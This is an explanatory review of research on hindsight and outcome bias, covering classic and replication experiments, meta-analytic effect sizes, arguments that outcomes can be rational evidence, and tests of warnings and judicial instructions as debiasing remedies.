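# Reducing hindsight and outcome bias: warnings, considering the opposite, accountability and outcome-blind review, with their use in judging AI behaviour

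## What are hindsight bias and outcome bias, and how large are they?

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event to have been more likely, or easier to foresee, after learning that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the quality of a decision by its result, even when the judge has all the information the decision maker had. Both can arise when people judge a choice someone else made under uncertainty, such as when a court decides whether a surgeon was negligent after the patient has died, a manager appraises a colleague whose new hire has failed, or a person rates an AI system's action after seeing its result. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that researchers outside psychology have connected hindsight bias with problems in clinical diagnosis, patent evaluation, legal adjudication, historical analysis and safety engineering.

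A judgment is *ex ante* if the judge makes it before learning the result, and *ex post* if made afterwards. *Debiasing* is any procedure meant to bring biased judgments closer to what they would be without the bias.

An everyday example shows how the two biases differ. A couple planning a garden party sees a forecast with a 20% chance of rain and decides against a tent because it is expensive. It rains. One guest says anybody could have seen it coming and, when pressed for a number, puts the chance as it stood the day before at 50%. He shows hindsight bias, because knowing that it rained has raised his estimate of how likely rain was. Another guest agrees that 20% was the right figure but still calls the decision foolish, although she would have called it sensible had the day stayed dry. She shows outcome bias, because the rain has changed her judgement of the decision without changing her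 estimate.

The first guest will probably think badly of the decision too, since going without a tent at a 50% chance of rain looks careless. Knowing the result can therefore affect the verdict in two ways, as Baron and Hershey (1988) explain in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. It can raise the judged probability, which lowers the opinion of the decision, or it can affect that opinion directly. To observe the direct effect alone, an experimenter has to tell the judges what the probability was. The distinction also matters for remedies, because a procedure that corrects the first guest's estimate would not correct the second guest's judgment.

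### The standard experiment

Most later work on hindsight bias follows the design of a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar historical or clinical event. One passage concerned the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkas of Nepal, with four possible results: a British victory, a Gurka victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. A foresight group read the passage alone. Four hindsight groups also read a sentence stating which result had occurred, a different one for each group. Only one result could be true, so three of these groups read a false report, and any effect of a false report could not come from students already knowing the history. All the students then estimated the probability of each result based on the passage, and rated how relevant each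 fact in it was.

Fischhoff ran this experiment six times, which gave 24 comparisons between a foresight group and a group that had read of a particular result. The hindsight group gave that result the higher probability in all 24. The gap ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points, with a mean of 10.8, and just over 70% of the hindsight judges gave a higher probability than the foresight group's average. The gap was widest for the British victory, which was rated 33.8% likely without the report and 57.2% with it. The Gurka victory, which never happened, was rated 21.3% likely without the report and 38.4% with it. Only 2.1% of the hindsight judges gave the reported result a probability of 100%. The report had a larger effect when the result had seemed less likely beforehand.

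Learning the outcome also changed how relevant the students found the evidence. The passage included the remark that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who had read of a British victory gave this remark 5.78, compared with 4.28 from a foresight group and 4.11 from students who had read of a Gurka victory.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as if they did not know what had happened. The mean gap was 9.2 points, slightly but not significantly smaller than in the first. In a third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the result, and the gap was 8.7 points. The third experiment is the most relevant to blame, because anyone who second-guesses a decision is also guessing what another person could see before the result was known.

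In *Hindsight Bias*, a review of a literature of more than 800 papers, Roese and Vohs (2012) call the comparison of separate groups the hypothetical design. As they describe it, the hindsight group is always told to disregard the result. Much of the hindsight bias in the literature is therefore what remains after people have tried to set aside what they know.

In the other common design, the memory design, the same person judges twice. On the eve of President Nixon's trips to China and the USSR in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall the probabilities they had given. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower probabilities to events they believed had not.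 Many events they had originally thought extremely unlikely did happen, but they remembered almost none of these as having seemed so unlikely.

### Outcome bias when the judge knows the odds

Baron and Hershey gave students descriptions of decisions, with the relevant probabilities, and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision. In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. On a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), the students gave the physician 0.85 on average if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if it failed, although the stated risk was 8% in both versions.

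| Experiment | People | What they judged | Mean rating after a good result minus mean rating after a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, on a scale from −3 to 3 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | 4.97 (surgery, physician decides); 4.15 (surgery, patient decides); 3.50 (testing) |
| 3 | 40 | Money gambles, from −30 to 30 | 9.91 |
| 4 | 29 | Physicians' decisions, from −30 to 30; the physician's future competence, from 0 to 100 | 2.90; 3.41 |
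| 5 | 111 | Whether to let another student choose gambles for both of them | No rating; more willing after wins, less after losses |

As shares of the whole scale, these gaps run from about 3% to about 17%. The gambles produced the widest gaps and are also the cleanest test, because the students in the third experiment knew that a fair roulette wheel alone determined the result, while a reader of a medical case may suspect that the physician knew something more. When a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, the students rated his decision at 7.5 if he won and at −6.5 if he lost. Even results he never experienced affected their judgments, since those who rated him for choosing the certain $200 thought better of him if the gamble would have lost.

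In the fifth experiment, the worse decision had the better outcome. Participants read about another student who played two rounds of a card game in which drawing a red card won $20 for both students. He drew first from a "mystery" deck with unknown proportions of red and black cards, then switched to an ordinary deck with 26 of each. Switching is sensible after a black card, because the mystery deck now looks worse, and a mistake after a red one. In one version of the story he drew red first and won both rounds, and in the other he drew black first and lost both. Of the people who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let him choose for them and one became less willing. Of those who read about the loser, who had decided better, three became more willing and 12 less.

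These students showed the bias even when they thought the result should not affect their ratings. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight people in the first experiment whether they should have taken the result into account. Seven said no, and the bias was significant among those seven. In the fourth experiment, the bias remained after they excluded ratings from anyone who thought the result was relevant.

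Twenty people are too few for a reliable estimate of the effect's size. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. This time each participant saw only one version. Physicians received an average rating of 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. Patients who had made the decision themselves received 1.76 and 0.90. The gaps were 1.10 and 0.77 in standard deviations (the measure *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers), compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in the original study.

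Several changes could account for the larger effects, and Aiyer and colleagues advise caution in comparing the effect sizes. Many of the original participants, who rated both versions of each case, said they had remembered their first rating and repeated it. The replication also used a single scenario, and its participants had to answer a question about whether the operation had succeeded before giving a rating, which may have drawn their attention to the result.

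The replication also differs from the original in that most of its participants thought the result *should* count. On a five-point scale, the average answer was between 4.1 and 4.5 in every condition, and only 44 people answered below the midpoint. Those 44 still showed the bias (*d* = 0.64), but the estimate is rough because the group is so small, with an interval of 0.21 to 1.08. The other participants' ratings followed a principle they were willing to defend, and whether that principle is always mistaken is a separate question.

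### What the average sizes mean

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, estimate the average size of hindsight bias, but not of outcome bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of .17 between knowing the result and the judgment, which they called small. They estimated that the bias might change the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people, and possibly none, depending on how familiar the task is and what people learn about the result. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 252 effect sizes from 95 studies and found a mean *d* of .39 (confidence interval .36 to .42).

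The two figures are close, since a correlation of .17 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35 when the groups are of equal size. If individual estimates follow a bell curve, a *d* of .39 means that about 65% of people who know the result give an estimate above the foresight group's average, compared with 50% if there were no bias. Fischhoff's figure is a little higher, at just over 70%.

Recent attempts to repeat his second experiment have had mixed results. According to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online register of replications, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a *d* of 0.60 with 890 people, and 0.40 with 608 people when they repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, a preregistered replication with 431 Brazilians, found no significant difference between the groups, and a small effect of 0.12 when they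 combined all the comparisons. The register also lists a failed replication by Pinto (2024), but its result is worded so much like Seda's that the two may come from one sample. The average of .39 is therefore a fair guide to what a new study will find, though it could find almost nothing.

Even so, a single medical or legal study can show a gap of a full standard deviation or more. Subject matter cannot fully explain such large gaps, because Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for almanac questions (facts such as the distance between two cities). Three features of design and scoring seem more important.

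Many studies of outcome bias compare a good result with a bad one but have no group that isn't told the result. If success raises the rating and failure lowers it, the gap between the two groups is the sum of both effects. Fischhoff's data show the same pattern for probabilities. Students who had read that the British won put the chance of a British victory at 57.2%, compared with 33.8% for the foresight group, which was not told the result, and 30.3% for students who had read that the Gurkas won. The first group's estimate is 23.4 points above the foresight group's and 26.9 points above that of the students who had read of a Gurka victory.

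Experimenters also tend to choose a single vivid case with an obvious cause, and Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias is greater when the cause is easy to name. The meta-analyses average over many events, including some that are poorly suited to showing the bias.

The last reason is that courts and review boards give yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose that jurors find a company negligent if they think the accident had a chance above 50%, and that without knowing about the accident their estimates average 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 16% of them would find negligence. If knowing about the accident raises every estimate by .39 of a standard deviation, the average rises only to 43.9%, but about 27% of the jurors would find negligence. The same bias would change hardly any verdicts in a case where nearly all the estimates started far from 50%.

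### Three causes and the remedies they suggest

Roese and Vohs sort the causes of hindsight bias into three kinds. The first is how memory and explanation work. Once people know a result, they recall facts that fit it more readily than facts that don't. In an experiment they describe by Carli (1999), participants read about a romantic encounter, and only some learned that it had ended in rape. A week later, those who knew the ending misremembered details of the evening in ways that matched it. People also look for a causal story to explain a result, and the better the story, the more inevitable the result appears. A decision record, which is a dated note written before the result of what people knew and expected, can stand in for a memory that has changed. Consider-the-opposite, in which the judge has to give reasons why things could have gone differently, brings back the neglected facts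 and makes the single story less convincing. But some thoughts about different results tend to strengthen hindsight bias because they also explain the actual result neatly. For example, the thought that an athlete would have won if she had trained harder also explains why she lost.

The second cause is that people mistake how easily they can understand an event for how likely it was. If they can quickly explain what happened, it seems to have been predictable. Experimenters have shown this by asking people for either two or ten explanations of how things might have gone otherwise. Finding two is easy and reduces the bias, but struggling to find ten makes people feel that there was no real alternative. The effect disappears when people can blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room. A review form should therefore ask for only two or three alternatives.

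Motives are the third cause. People want the world to be orderly, and those with a stronger need for order show more hindsight bias. People also want to avoid blame, which can increase or reduce the bias. Somebody who was in control when something failed may claim that nobody could have seen it coming, whereas a bystander may insist that it was obvious. Israeli supporters of Benjamin Netanyahu, for instance, showed more hindsight bias after his defeat in the 1999 election than his opponents did. The natural remedies are to make judges justify their judgments, which changes what they stand to gain or lose, or to choose reviewers with no stake in the answer. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham concluded from an asymmetry in their data that motives are probably not the main cause. If they are right, incentives alone will do little for a judge whose memory of the evidence has already changed.

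All three causes concern hindsight bias. Baron and Hershey proposed others for outcome bias: people overextend the sensible rule that bad results are a sign of bad decisions, the result draws attention to arguments consistent with it, and some people treat luck as a lasting personal trait. They could test only the attention explanation, which held in some conditions but not others. In outcome-blind review, the evaluator rates the decision before learning the result, or without ever learning it. This method does not depend on which explanation is correct, because the result cannot influence the rating. It is hard to do in practice because reviewers often know the result before the review begins.

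A remedy that targets a cause of the bias may still not work. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not produce smaller effects than studies that left it alone, whereas attempts to increase the bias succeeded. Roese and Vohs, however, call considering the opposite consistently effective. An average over very different remedies can hide one that works, so remedies need to be compared one by one on a common scale.

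### The share of bias removed

One such scale is the share of bias removed:

share of bias removed = (untreated hindsight group − treated hindsight group) ÷ (untreated hindsight group − foresight group)

Suppose engineers estimate the chance that a pump seal would fail within a year. Those who do not know what happened say 30% on average, and those who know that it failed say 50%, so the bias is 20 points. A third group also knows that it failed but goes through a debiasing procedure before estimating, and says 45%. The procedure has removed 5 of the 20 points, or 25% of the bias. A share of zero means that the procedure did nothing, a negative share that it made the bias worse, and a share above 100% that people overcorrected. The formula also works for ratings of a decision, provided that one group rates the decision without being told any result.

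That condition excludes a good deal of research. Aiyer and colleagues had no such group, nor did Baron and Hershey in the medical cases, so it is unclear how much of the gap in either study came from praise for success and how much from blame for failure. Fischhoff's experiments allow a rough estimate. The gap fell from 10.8 points to 9.2, or by about 15%, when students tried to answer as if they did not know the result. The two averages come from different sets of comparisons and the difference between them was not statistically significant, so the true reduction could easily be zero.

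The measure is unreliable when the bias is small. If the untreated groups differ by only 4 points, a chance movement of 2 points in the treated group changes the share by 50 percentage points. A procedure may also affect people who have no bias to remove. Asking engineers for reasons why the seal might have held could lower everybody's estimate, even among those who never learned that it failed. To detect this, an experimenter must also give the procedure to a foresight group. Without that group, a procedure that lowers all judges' estimates will seem to have removed some of the bias.

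## When is it right to let the result change the verdict?

Measuring the share of bias removed means treating the foresight group's average as the right answer. That is fair only if the result isn't useful evidence, and it often is. For example, a patient's death may be the first sign that a surgeon skipped a check. A judge who doesn't let the death raise her suspicion at all is ignoring evidence, and a remedy that trained her to do so would make her judgments worse.

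### What one failure is worth

Suppose that a workshop services brakes. Careless work fails within a year 20% of the time, and careful work 5%. An inspector who knows nothing about a particular job thinks it equally likely to have been careless or careful, and then the brakes fail. Out of 200 such jobs, the 100 careless ones would produce 20 failures and the 100 careful ones would produce 5, so 20 of every 25 failures come from careless work. The inspector should raise the chance of carelessness from 50% to 80%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

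chance of carelessness after a failure = (0.5 × 0.20) ÷ (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.80

The failure multiplies the odds that the work was careless by four, because careless work fails four times as often as careful work. How much this changes the inspector's judgement depends on what she already knew.

| What the inspector knew before the failure | Chance of carelessness before | Chance after one failure |
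|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the job | 50% | 80% |
| The mechanic has a good reputation | 10% | 31% |
| A detailed log shows almost every step done properly | 1% | 4% |
| She watched the whole job, and it was careful | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the failure gives her no new information about the mechanic's work. She already knows that he was careful, and 5% of careful jobs fail. If she had instead watched him skip a step, she would have known before the brakes failed that he was careless, and the failure would not have made his work any more careless.

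Several results are better evidence than one. If the mechanic takes the same care over every job and the failures are independent of each other, three failures in three jobs raise the chance of carelessness from 50% to 98%. But successes count too, so one failure in ten jobs leaves the chance at 46%, slightly below the starting 50%, while two failures in ten raise it to 80% and three to 95%. Reviews usually follow a failure, and a reviewer who looks only at the failed job will put the chance of carelessness at 80%, even when the mechanic's full record of one failure in ten jobs supports 46%.

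### A defence of hindsight bias

The inspector used the failure to judge how the mechanic had worked. Hedden (2019), in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, a philosophical paper, makes a parallel argument about evidence: it is often rational to think that the earlier evidence pointed more strongly to an event once one knows that the event happened. In symbols, let H be the event, S the degree to which the decision maker's evidence supported H, and t a threshold for strong support. A judge shows hindsight bias, on Hedden's definition, if

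P(S > t | H) > P(S > t)

In words, she thinks strong support more likely once she knows that H is true. Hedden gives two independent reasons why she often should.

One reason to let the result change the verdict is that it can reveal something about what the evidence was. For example, a juror may have to judge how likely a derailment had looked to a railway company. The juror may have read expert testimony and official warnings about the track, but no briefing can convey everything that a long-serving employee has seen. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so the derailment suggests that some of what the employee saw pointed towards one.

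The other reason applies even if the judge has all the evidence, because she may be unsure what it means. Hedden imagines someone analysing raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer who cannot remember how to write one step of the calculation. One version of the step gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of the cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. She has no way to choose between them, so she is 50% confident that a particular exposed person will fall ill. If she then hears that he did, by Bayes' rule she should raise her confidence in the first version from 50% to 99.9%, because the outcome is evidence about how to interpret the data she already had.

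This second reason adds a condition to the last row of the table. The inspector who watched the whole job learns nothing from the failure, but only because she also knows that 5% of such jobs fail. If she were unsure whether the mechanic's method was sound, the failure should lower her opinion of it. So a judge has the full basis of a decision only when she knows both the facts and the odds.

Hedden considers the objection that a perfect reasoner would never be unsure what her evidence supports, since she could work it out by thought alone. He replies with a case from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a perfect reasoner proves a theorem and then hears that her coffee contained a drug that makes 99% of people commit subtle logical errors without noticing. It would be unreasonable for her to stay certain of the proof, even though it is correct. Hedden does not claim that this settles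 the matter, but he adds that even if perfect reasoners do have such certainty, people who lack it should still adjust their view of what the evidence supported when they learn the result, which is enough to justify the adjustment in a court or a review board.

### How much of the gap could be warranted?

Hedden calls his defence partial and says people may adjust too far, or adjust because they want closure. His argument shows which direction a judge should adjust in, but the judge needs a separate test to decide how far.

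One such test follows from the arithmetic of probability. If news of a British victory raises someone's estimate of how likely that victory had looked, news that the British did not win must lower it, and the two changes must cancel out when each is weighted by its probability. In Fischhoff's experiment on the Gurka war, the report of a British victory raised the average estimate by 23.4 points, from 33.8%. To balance that, reports of the other endings would have to lower it by about 12 points on average. Students who read of a Gurka victory lowered it by 3.5. They were only one of three such groups, and group averages are a rough stand-in for one person's beliefs, but the comparison suggests that the students told of a British victory raised their estimates more than the evidence justified.

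In *Assessing the Evidence for Outcome Bias and Hindsight Bias*, Gerken (2024) restates Hedden's reasons as two principles and argues that psychologists often already recognise them, use them in their explanations and design studies around them. He concludes that there is ample evidence for both biases. Baron and Hershey's gambles support him. The odds on the roulette wheel were known, so the result gave no information about the quality of the decision, yet students still judged decisions by it. Gerken's reply is weaker for experiments in which people have to estimate the odds from a short description, because the result could then be evidence about those odds.

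Hedden also concludes that debiasing methods such as consider-the-opposite could make judgments less accurate. Whether they do depends on how much of the shift caused by knowing the result is warranted. Suppose that knowing the result raises a judge's estimate by 20 points, of which 5 are warranted. Without debiasing, the estimate is 15 points too high. A method that removes the whole increase leaves it 5 points too low, which is an improvement. Removing the whole increase makes the estimate less accurate only if more than half of the increase was warranted.

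### Judging what somebody else knew

Courts seldom know the odds as exactly as a roulette player does. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, a law professor's article on evidence, argues that judging other people in hindsight has what he calls a "rational twin". When people ask what they themselves would have thought without knowing the result, using the result to answer is, in his view, a plain error. But a juror who asks what a manufacturer knew about a product may rightly use the accident as evidence, provided that the manufacturer was in a position to know about the danger and is now unable or unwilling to reveal everything it knew.

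Sanchirico sketches an experiment with two urns of 100 balls. One urn has 75 red balls and 25 black, the other has 25 red and 75 black, and a coin toss decides which is used. A first group sees one ball drawn, which then goes back into the urn. If the ball is red, they should think it 75% likely that the urn is the mostly red one, and if it is black, 25%. A second group knows that this draw took place but not its colour, so they think red and black equally likely. The experimenter then draws a red ball in front of everybody. The second group should now think it 75% likely that the urn is mostly red, which changes their estimate of what the first group saw:

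chance that the first group saw red = (0.75 × 0.75) + (0.25 × 0.25) = 0.625

The public draw stands for the accident, and the private draw stands for the manufacturer's inside knowledge. The accident should raise a juror's estimate of the chance that the manufacturer had a warning from 50% to 62.5%. The confidence that the second group should attribute to the first rises even less, from 50% to about 56% when averaged over the two possible colours of the private draw, although the second group's own belief about the urn has risen by 25 points. A juror who assumes that the danger was as plain to the manufacturer then as it is to her now is inferring far more than the accident justifies.

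Sanchirico accepts that a real bias may sit on top of the rational adjustment, but he worries that experiments that do not separate the two will overstate the bias and lead lawmakers to choose remedies that are too strong. He also speculates that jurors may adjust less than the result warrants, in which case hindsight bias would help make up the difference. His search of the large legal literature on hindsight bias found only two references to the rational use of results, both in footnotes. Gerken's defence of psychologists therefore does not extend to the legal writers who had applied their findings. Wittlin has since also argued, in the law review article *Hindsight Evidence*, that bad outcomes can be evidence of bad decisions.

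Sanchirico states a limit to this argument. The accident is a proxy for what the defendant knew, so it adds nothing if a court can fully establish that knowledge by other means. Test reports and internal emails from before the accident are better evidence of what the defendant knew, and the more of them a court has, the less weight it should give the accident.

The online essay *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* disputes even Sanchirico's verdict on judging one's own earlier opinion. It argues that people who are unsure exactly what they thought, and who trust their own judgment, should conclude from an event that they had half expected it. A commenter objected that there is no hidden "real" opinion to discover, because if someone honestly gave a probability, that was her probability, and the result can only change how she now interprets the old evidence. The dispute matters little if she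 wrote the number down at the time, because she can look it up.

### Do people themselves regard the effect as a mistake?

Another way to find the target is to ask what people think when they can see that only the result differs. Kneer and Skoczeń (2022), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, did this with a story about a strawberry farmer, Ms Russel, whose fruit pickers live near a river that flooded two years ago. She has paid for flood protection in the past, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In one ending, the river stays low all season. In the other, a night of torrential rain "that nobody saw coming" floods the houses, and a worker and his two children die.

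In the first experiment, 169 Americans each read one ending. Those who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely, and rated Ms Russel as more negligent, blameworthy and deserving of punishment. The gap was .70 standard deviations for blame and 1.18 for punishment. In Kneer and Skoczeń's statistical analysis, the probability and negligence ratings accounted for nearly all of the effect on blame, but only about a third of the effect on punishment. Many people apparently wanted to punish her more just because people had died, whatever the risk had been.

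In the second experiment, 84 people read both endings side by side, each about a different farmer. The gap fell to .49 for blame and .63 for punishment. More than 60% of participants gave the two farmers identical ratings on every question except punishment, where 49% did. Participants rated probability with a slider that made it hard to hit an exact number, so Kneer and Skoczeń counted answers within 5 points out of 100 as the same. By that measure, about 80% rated the probabilities equally (79% for the objective chance of a flood and 80% for how likely it looked to the farmer).

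Kneer and Skoczeń infer that, by most people's own standards, a result should not change judgments of probability or negligence, and they say the same more tentatively about blame. They regard punishment as different because many people still punished the unlucky farmer more after comparing the cases. However, they suggest that part of the larger gap in punishment found when separate groups judged the cases may be a mistake.

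Their design rules out the idea that people simply mean by "probability" something that goes up when the event occurs, but it does not refute Hedden. Someone who sees two farmers in the same situation, one flooded and the other not, learns from both results about a risk the farmers share, so she should give both the same figure even if she treats results as evidence. Equal ratings therefore cannot show that a person who read only about the flood was wrong to raise her estimate. Judgments of the ending with the words "nobody saw coming" are stronger evidence of error. Those words make it unlikely that Ms Russel had a private warning, yet readers of that ending still judged her more negligent.

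The remaining gaps are also hard to interpret. Kneer and Skoczeń note that a bias could persist even when people compare the cases, so a gap of .49 for blame does not prove that people think blame should depend on luck. Conversely, people who see both cases may guess what the experiment is about and make their answers match. Partly to avoid this, Aiyer and colleagues showed each person only one version. They found that even the belief that the result should count varied with the result people read about, which makes polls of people's principles an unreliable guide. When a physician had made the decision, people who read that the operation succeeded rated the result's importance at 4.49 out of 5, compared with 4.13 among those who read that it failed.

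### Where the result may count

A result can properly change a judge's estimate of a risk. If 80 of 1,000 patients have died from a bypass operation, the death of the next patient raises the estimated risk only from 8% to about 8.1%. The physician could not have used the new figure when he decided.

A result can also give the judge a reason to look for facts she has not seen, such as whether the physician overlooked a warning in the patient's notes. What she finds should then replace the death as evidence about his decision. If he overlooked a warning, he made the same mistake whether the patient lived or died. If he knew the odds and weighed them sensibly, she has resolved the suspicion that the death raised, and lowering his rating anyway would count the death twice. When the facts and odds behind a decision are fully visible, the foresight group's rating is the right target. When some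 of these stay hidden, the right rating usually lies somewhere between those of the foresight and hindsight groups, and a remedy that removes the whole gap may overcorrect.

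## Does it help to warn judges or tell them to ignore the result?

The easiest remedy is to tell people about the bias and ask them to resist it. Fischhoff tried this in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information* (1976), a report that became a journal article the following year. He gave 109 volunteers 27 two-choice general-knowledge questions with the correct answer already circled, and asked how likely they would have thought each answer if they had not seen the circle. One group received only this request. Another group also read that their responses were extremely important and that they should give the task as much attention as they could.

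The last group read a full warning that people exaggerate how much they would have known. In its example, people who knew the answer said they would have given it a probability of 60%, while people who did not know it gave 50%. Participants also read about one cause of the error, and were advised to look for reasons why the wrong answer might have seemed right and asked not to overcorrect.

Neither addition worked. In an earlier experiment, 68 people who judged the same questions without seeing the answers gave the correct ones an average probability of 52.6%. The average was 62.2% in the group that received only the request, 61.8% in the group that Fischhoff also urged to concentrate, and 63.1% in the group that he also warned. Compared with the request alone, urging people to concentrate reduced the bias by 4% and warning them increased it by 9%, but both differences are small enough to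 be chance. Fischhoff did not assign people to groups at random, but this is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit. Warnings also failed in two 1978 studies, one by Wood and one by Kurtz and Garfield.

### Why knowing about the bias is not enough

According to the psychologists Wilson and Brekke, people can correct a bias only if they want to, know its direction and size, and are able to adjust their judgment accordingly (cited in Weber, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025, *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*).

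Fischhoff's warning gave people the direction and rough size of the bias. If they had taken 10 points off every correct answer, their average would have been almost exactly right. But many of their individual answers would still have been wrong, because the bias was larger for more surprising answers, as it had been in Fischhoff's earlier experiment. In that experiment, people who did not know that Aladdin was Chinese gave that answer a probability of 13%, while people who knew it thought they would have given it 32%. When asked how many dwarfs Snow White met, people who had not seen the answer already gave seven a probability of 98.6%, which left almost no room for bias. So a judge who knows the average size of the bias still does not know how much to correct her estimate in a particular case.

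The warning did not help. Fischhoff fitted a line to each group's answers, and the lines for the warned group and the group given only the request were nearly identical. On both lines, a correct answer that uninformed people thought 20% likely was rated about 39% likely.

Fischhoff thought that people failed to adjust because they fit a new fact into everything else they know as soon as they hear it, without noticing, and so cannot separate it out when later asked to ignore it. He compared them to jurors told to disregard evidence they have already heard. He also admitted that a failed warning does not show what went wrong, because the researcher may have misunderstood the cause or explained it badly.

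There is some evidence that people can recover part of their earlier view if they have a reason to reject what they learned. Hasher, Attig and Alba (1981), in *I knew it all along*, told participants the answers and then tried to convince them that this information was invalid. The bias appeared as usual in an experiment where this failed, but was disrupted in another where it succeeded. Someone reviewing a real accident has no reason to reject the outcome, because the accident did happen.

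### A judge's instruction in a flood case

American negligence law requires jurors to judge a defendant by what was known before the accident. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether an instruction from the judge would help jurors do this. In their study, 76 Stanford undergraduates each listened to one of three versions of a recording with slides, which lasted about 30 minutes.

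In the foresight version, 25 students played members of a city planning committee deciding whether to pay an operator to watch the city's drawbridge during the winter, when the river normally froze and no boats passed. Without an operator to raise the bridge, ice or debris could get stuck under it and cause a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1,000,000 of damage. Kamin and Rachlinski used a legal rule from Judge Learned Hand, under which a precaution is required if it costs less than the damage multiplied by its probability. The students therefore had to vote for the operator if they thought the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

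The 25 students heard six witnesses. A meteorologist testified that the river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years but had never reached the height of the new bridge. An engineer warned that debris could form a dam, and two dock inspectors disagreed about how often boats broke loose in winter. Six of the students (24%) voted to hire the operator.

The other students heard the same evidence presented as a trial. The city had decided not to hire an operator. A barge and blocks of ice had then lodged under the bridge, and the flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told the students to estimate the probability from the information available when the city made its decision, "not as of now". Even so, 15 of 26 students (57.7%) found the city liable. The gap of almost 34 points remained despite the judge's instruction to ignore what happened later.

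The last 25 students heard additional instructions. Before the witnesses spoke, the judge told them that it might be hard to estimate the probability because the accident had already happened, and asked them to consider how events could have turned out differently. At the end he reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways the flood might have happened differently or not at all. The city's lawyer also asked them to imagine that there had been no flood. Fourteen of the 25 students (56.0%) found the city liable.

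share of bias removed = (57.7 − 56.0) ÷ (57.7 − 24.0) = 1.7 ÷ 33.7 ≈ 5%

This figure is very uncertain because the groups were small. A single student changing her mind would have moved the share by about 12 percentage points. A rough 95% interval for the effect of the extra instructions, based on the numbers of students in each group, runs from 29 points fewer findings of liability to 25 points more. The experiment offers no evidence that the instructions helped, but they could still have removed half of the bias.

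Kamin and Rachlinski suggest the students may have missed the instructions in a long recording, or heard them but not followed them. The judge asked students to think of other outcomes but did not make them write any down, whereas the studies that had reduced the bias required people to state reasons or list facts. Kamin and Rachlinski therefore propose a verdict form that would require jurors to write out the alternatives.

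Another possible reason the advice on estimating the probability did not help is that some students had already decided on the verdict and then chose a number to justify it. Of the 76 students, 14 put the chance of a flood at 5% and 11 put it at 15%, which are convenient figures on either side of the 10% threshold. Among those who found the city liable or voted to hire the operator, the average estimate was about the same with hindsight (17.8%) as without it (15.9%). Kamin and Rachlinski concede that they cannot rule out this explanation from their data.

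Part of the gap may also have nothing to do with hindsight. Students may have been readier to find fault in a trial because its purpose is to assign blame, whereas a planning meeting is about what to do. A warning about hindsight could not remove that part of the gap.

### Two instructions that appeared to work

Weber and colleagues tested an instruction to ignore the outcome on 52 first-year psychology students and 49 psychologists and psychiatrists who regularly worked with offenders. Everyone read half a page about a young man who had served a prison sentence for murdering his mother and who seemed to present a fairly low risk of violence. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that he went on to commit a violent offence. A third group read this too, but was told not to consider it, because nobody could have known it at the time of the assessment. Everyone then rated, from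 0 to 100, his risk of reoffending at the time of his release.

Students who did not know about the offence gave an average rating of 57.35. Those who knew about it gave 78.47 without the instruction and 63.94 with it, so the instruction removed 14.5 of the 21.1 points of bias, or 69%. After adjusting for gender, Weber and colleagues found a bias of 22.2 points without the instruction and a statistically non-significant 5.9 points with it.

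The professionals' average rating was 44.64 without knowing about the offence, 49.73 knowing about it and 45.23 with the instruction. Their bias of about 5 points was not significant, so the instruction had little bias to remove. Weber and colleagues suggest that training and regular scrutiny by colleagues and courts had taught the professionals to guard against the bias. That is possible, since 85% of them said they were aware of cognitive biases in forensic work, compared with 37% of the students. But the professionals were also older and better educated than the students, and their average rating was lower even without knowledge of the offence.

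Each group had 13 to 22 people, so the estimates are rough. The adjusted bias among the professionals has a standard error of 7.6 points, so the data are compatible with no bias or with a bias of about 20 points, nearly as large as the students'. For the students, the average ratings and their spread give an interval of about 2 to 27 points for the reduction in bias. The instruction probably had some effect, but it may have removed anywhere from a tenth of the bias to all of it.

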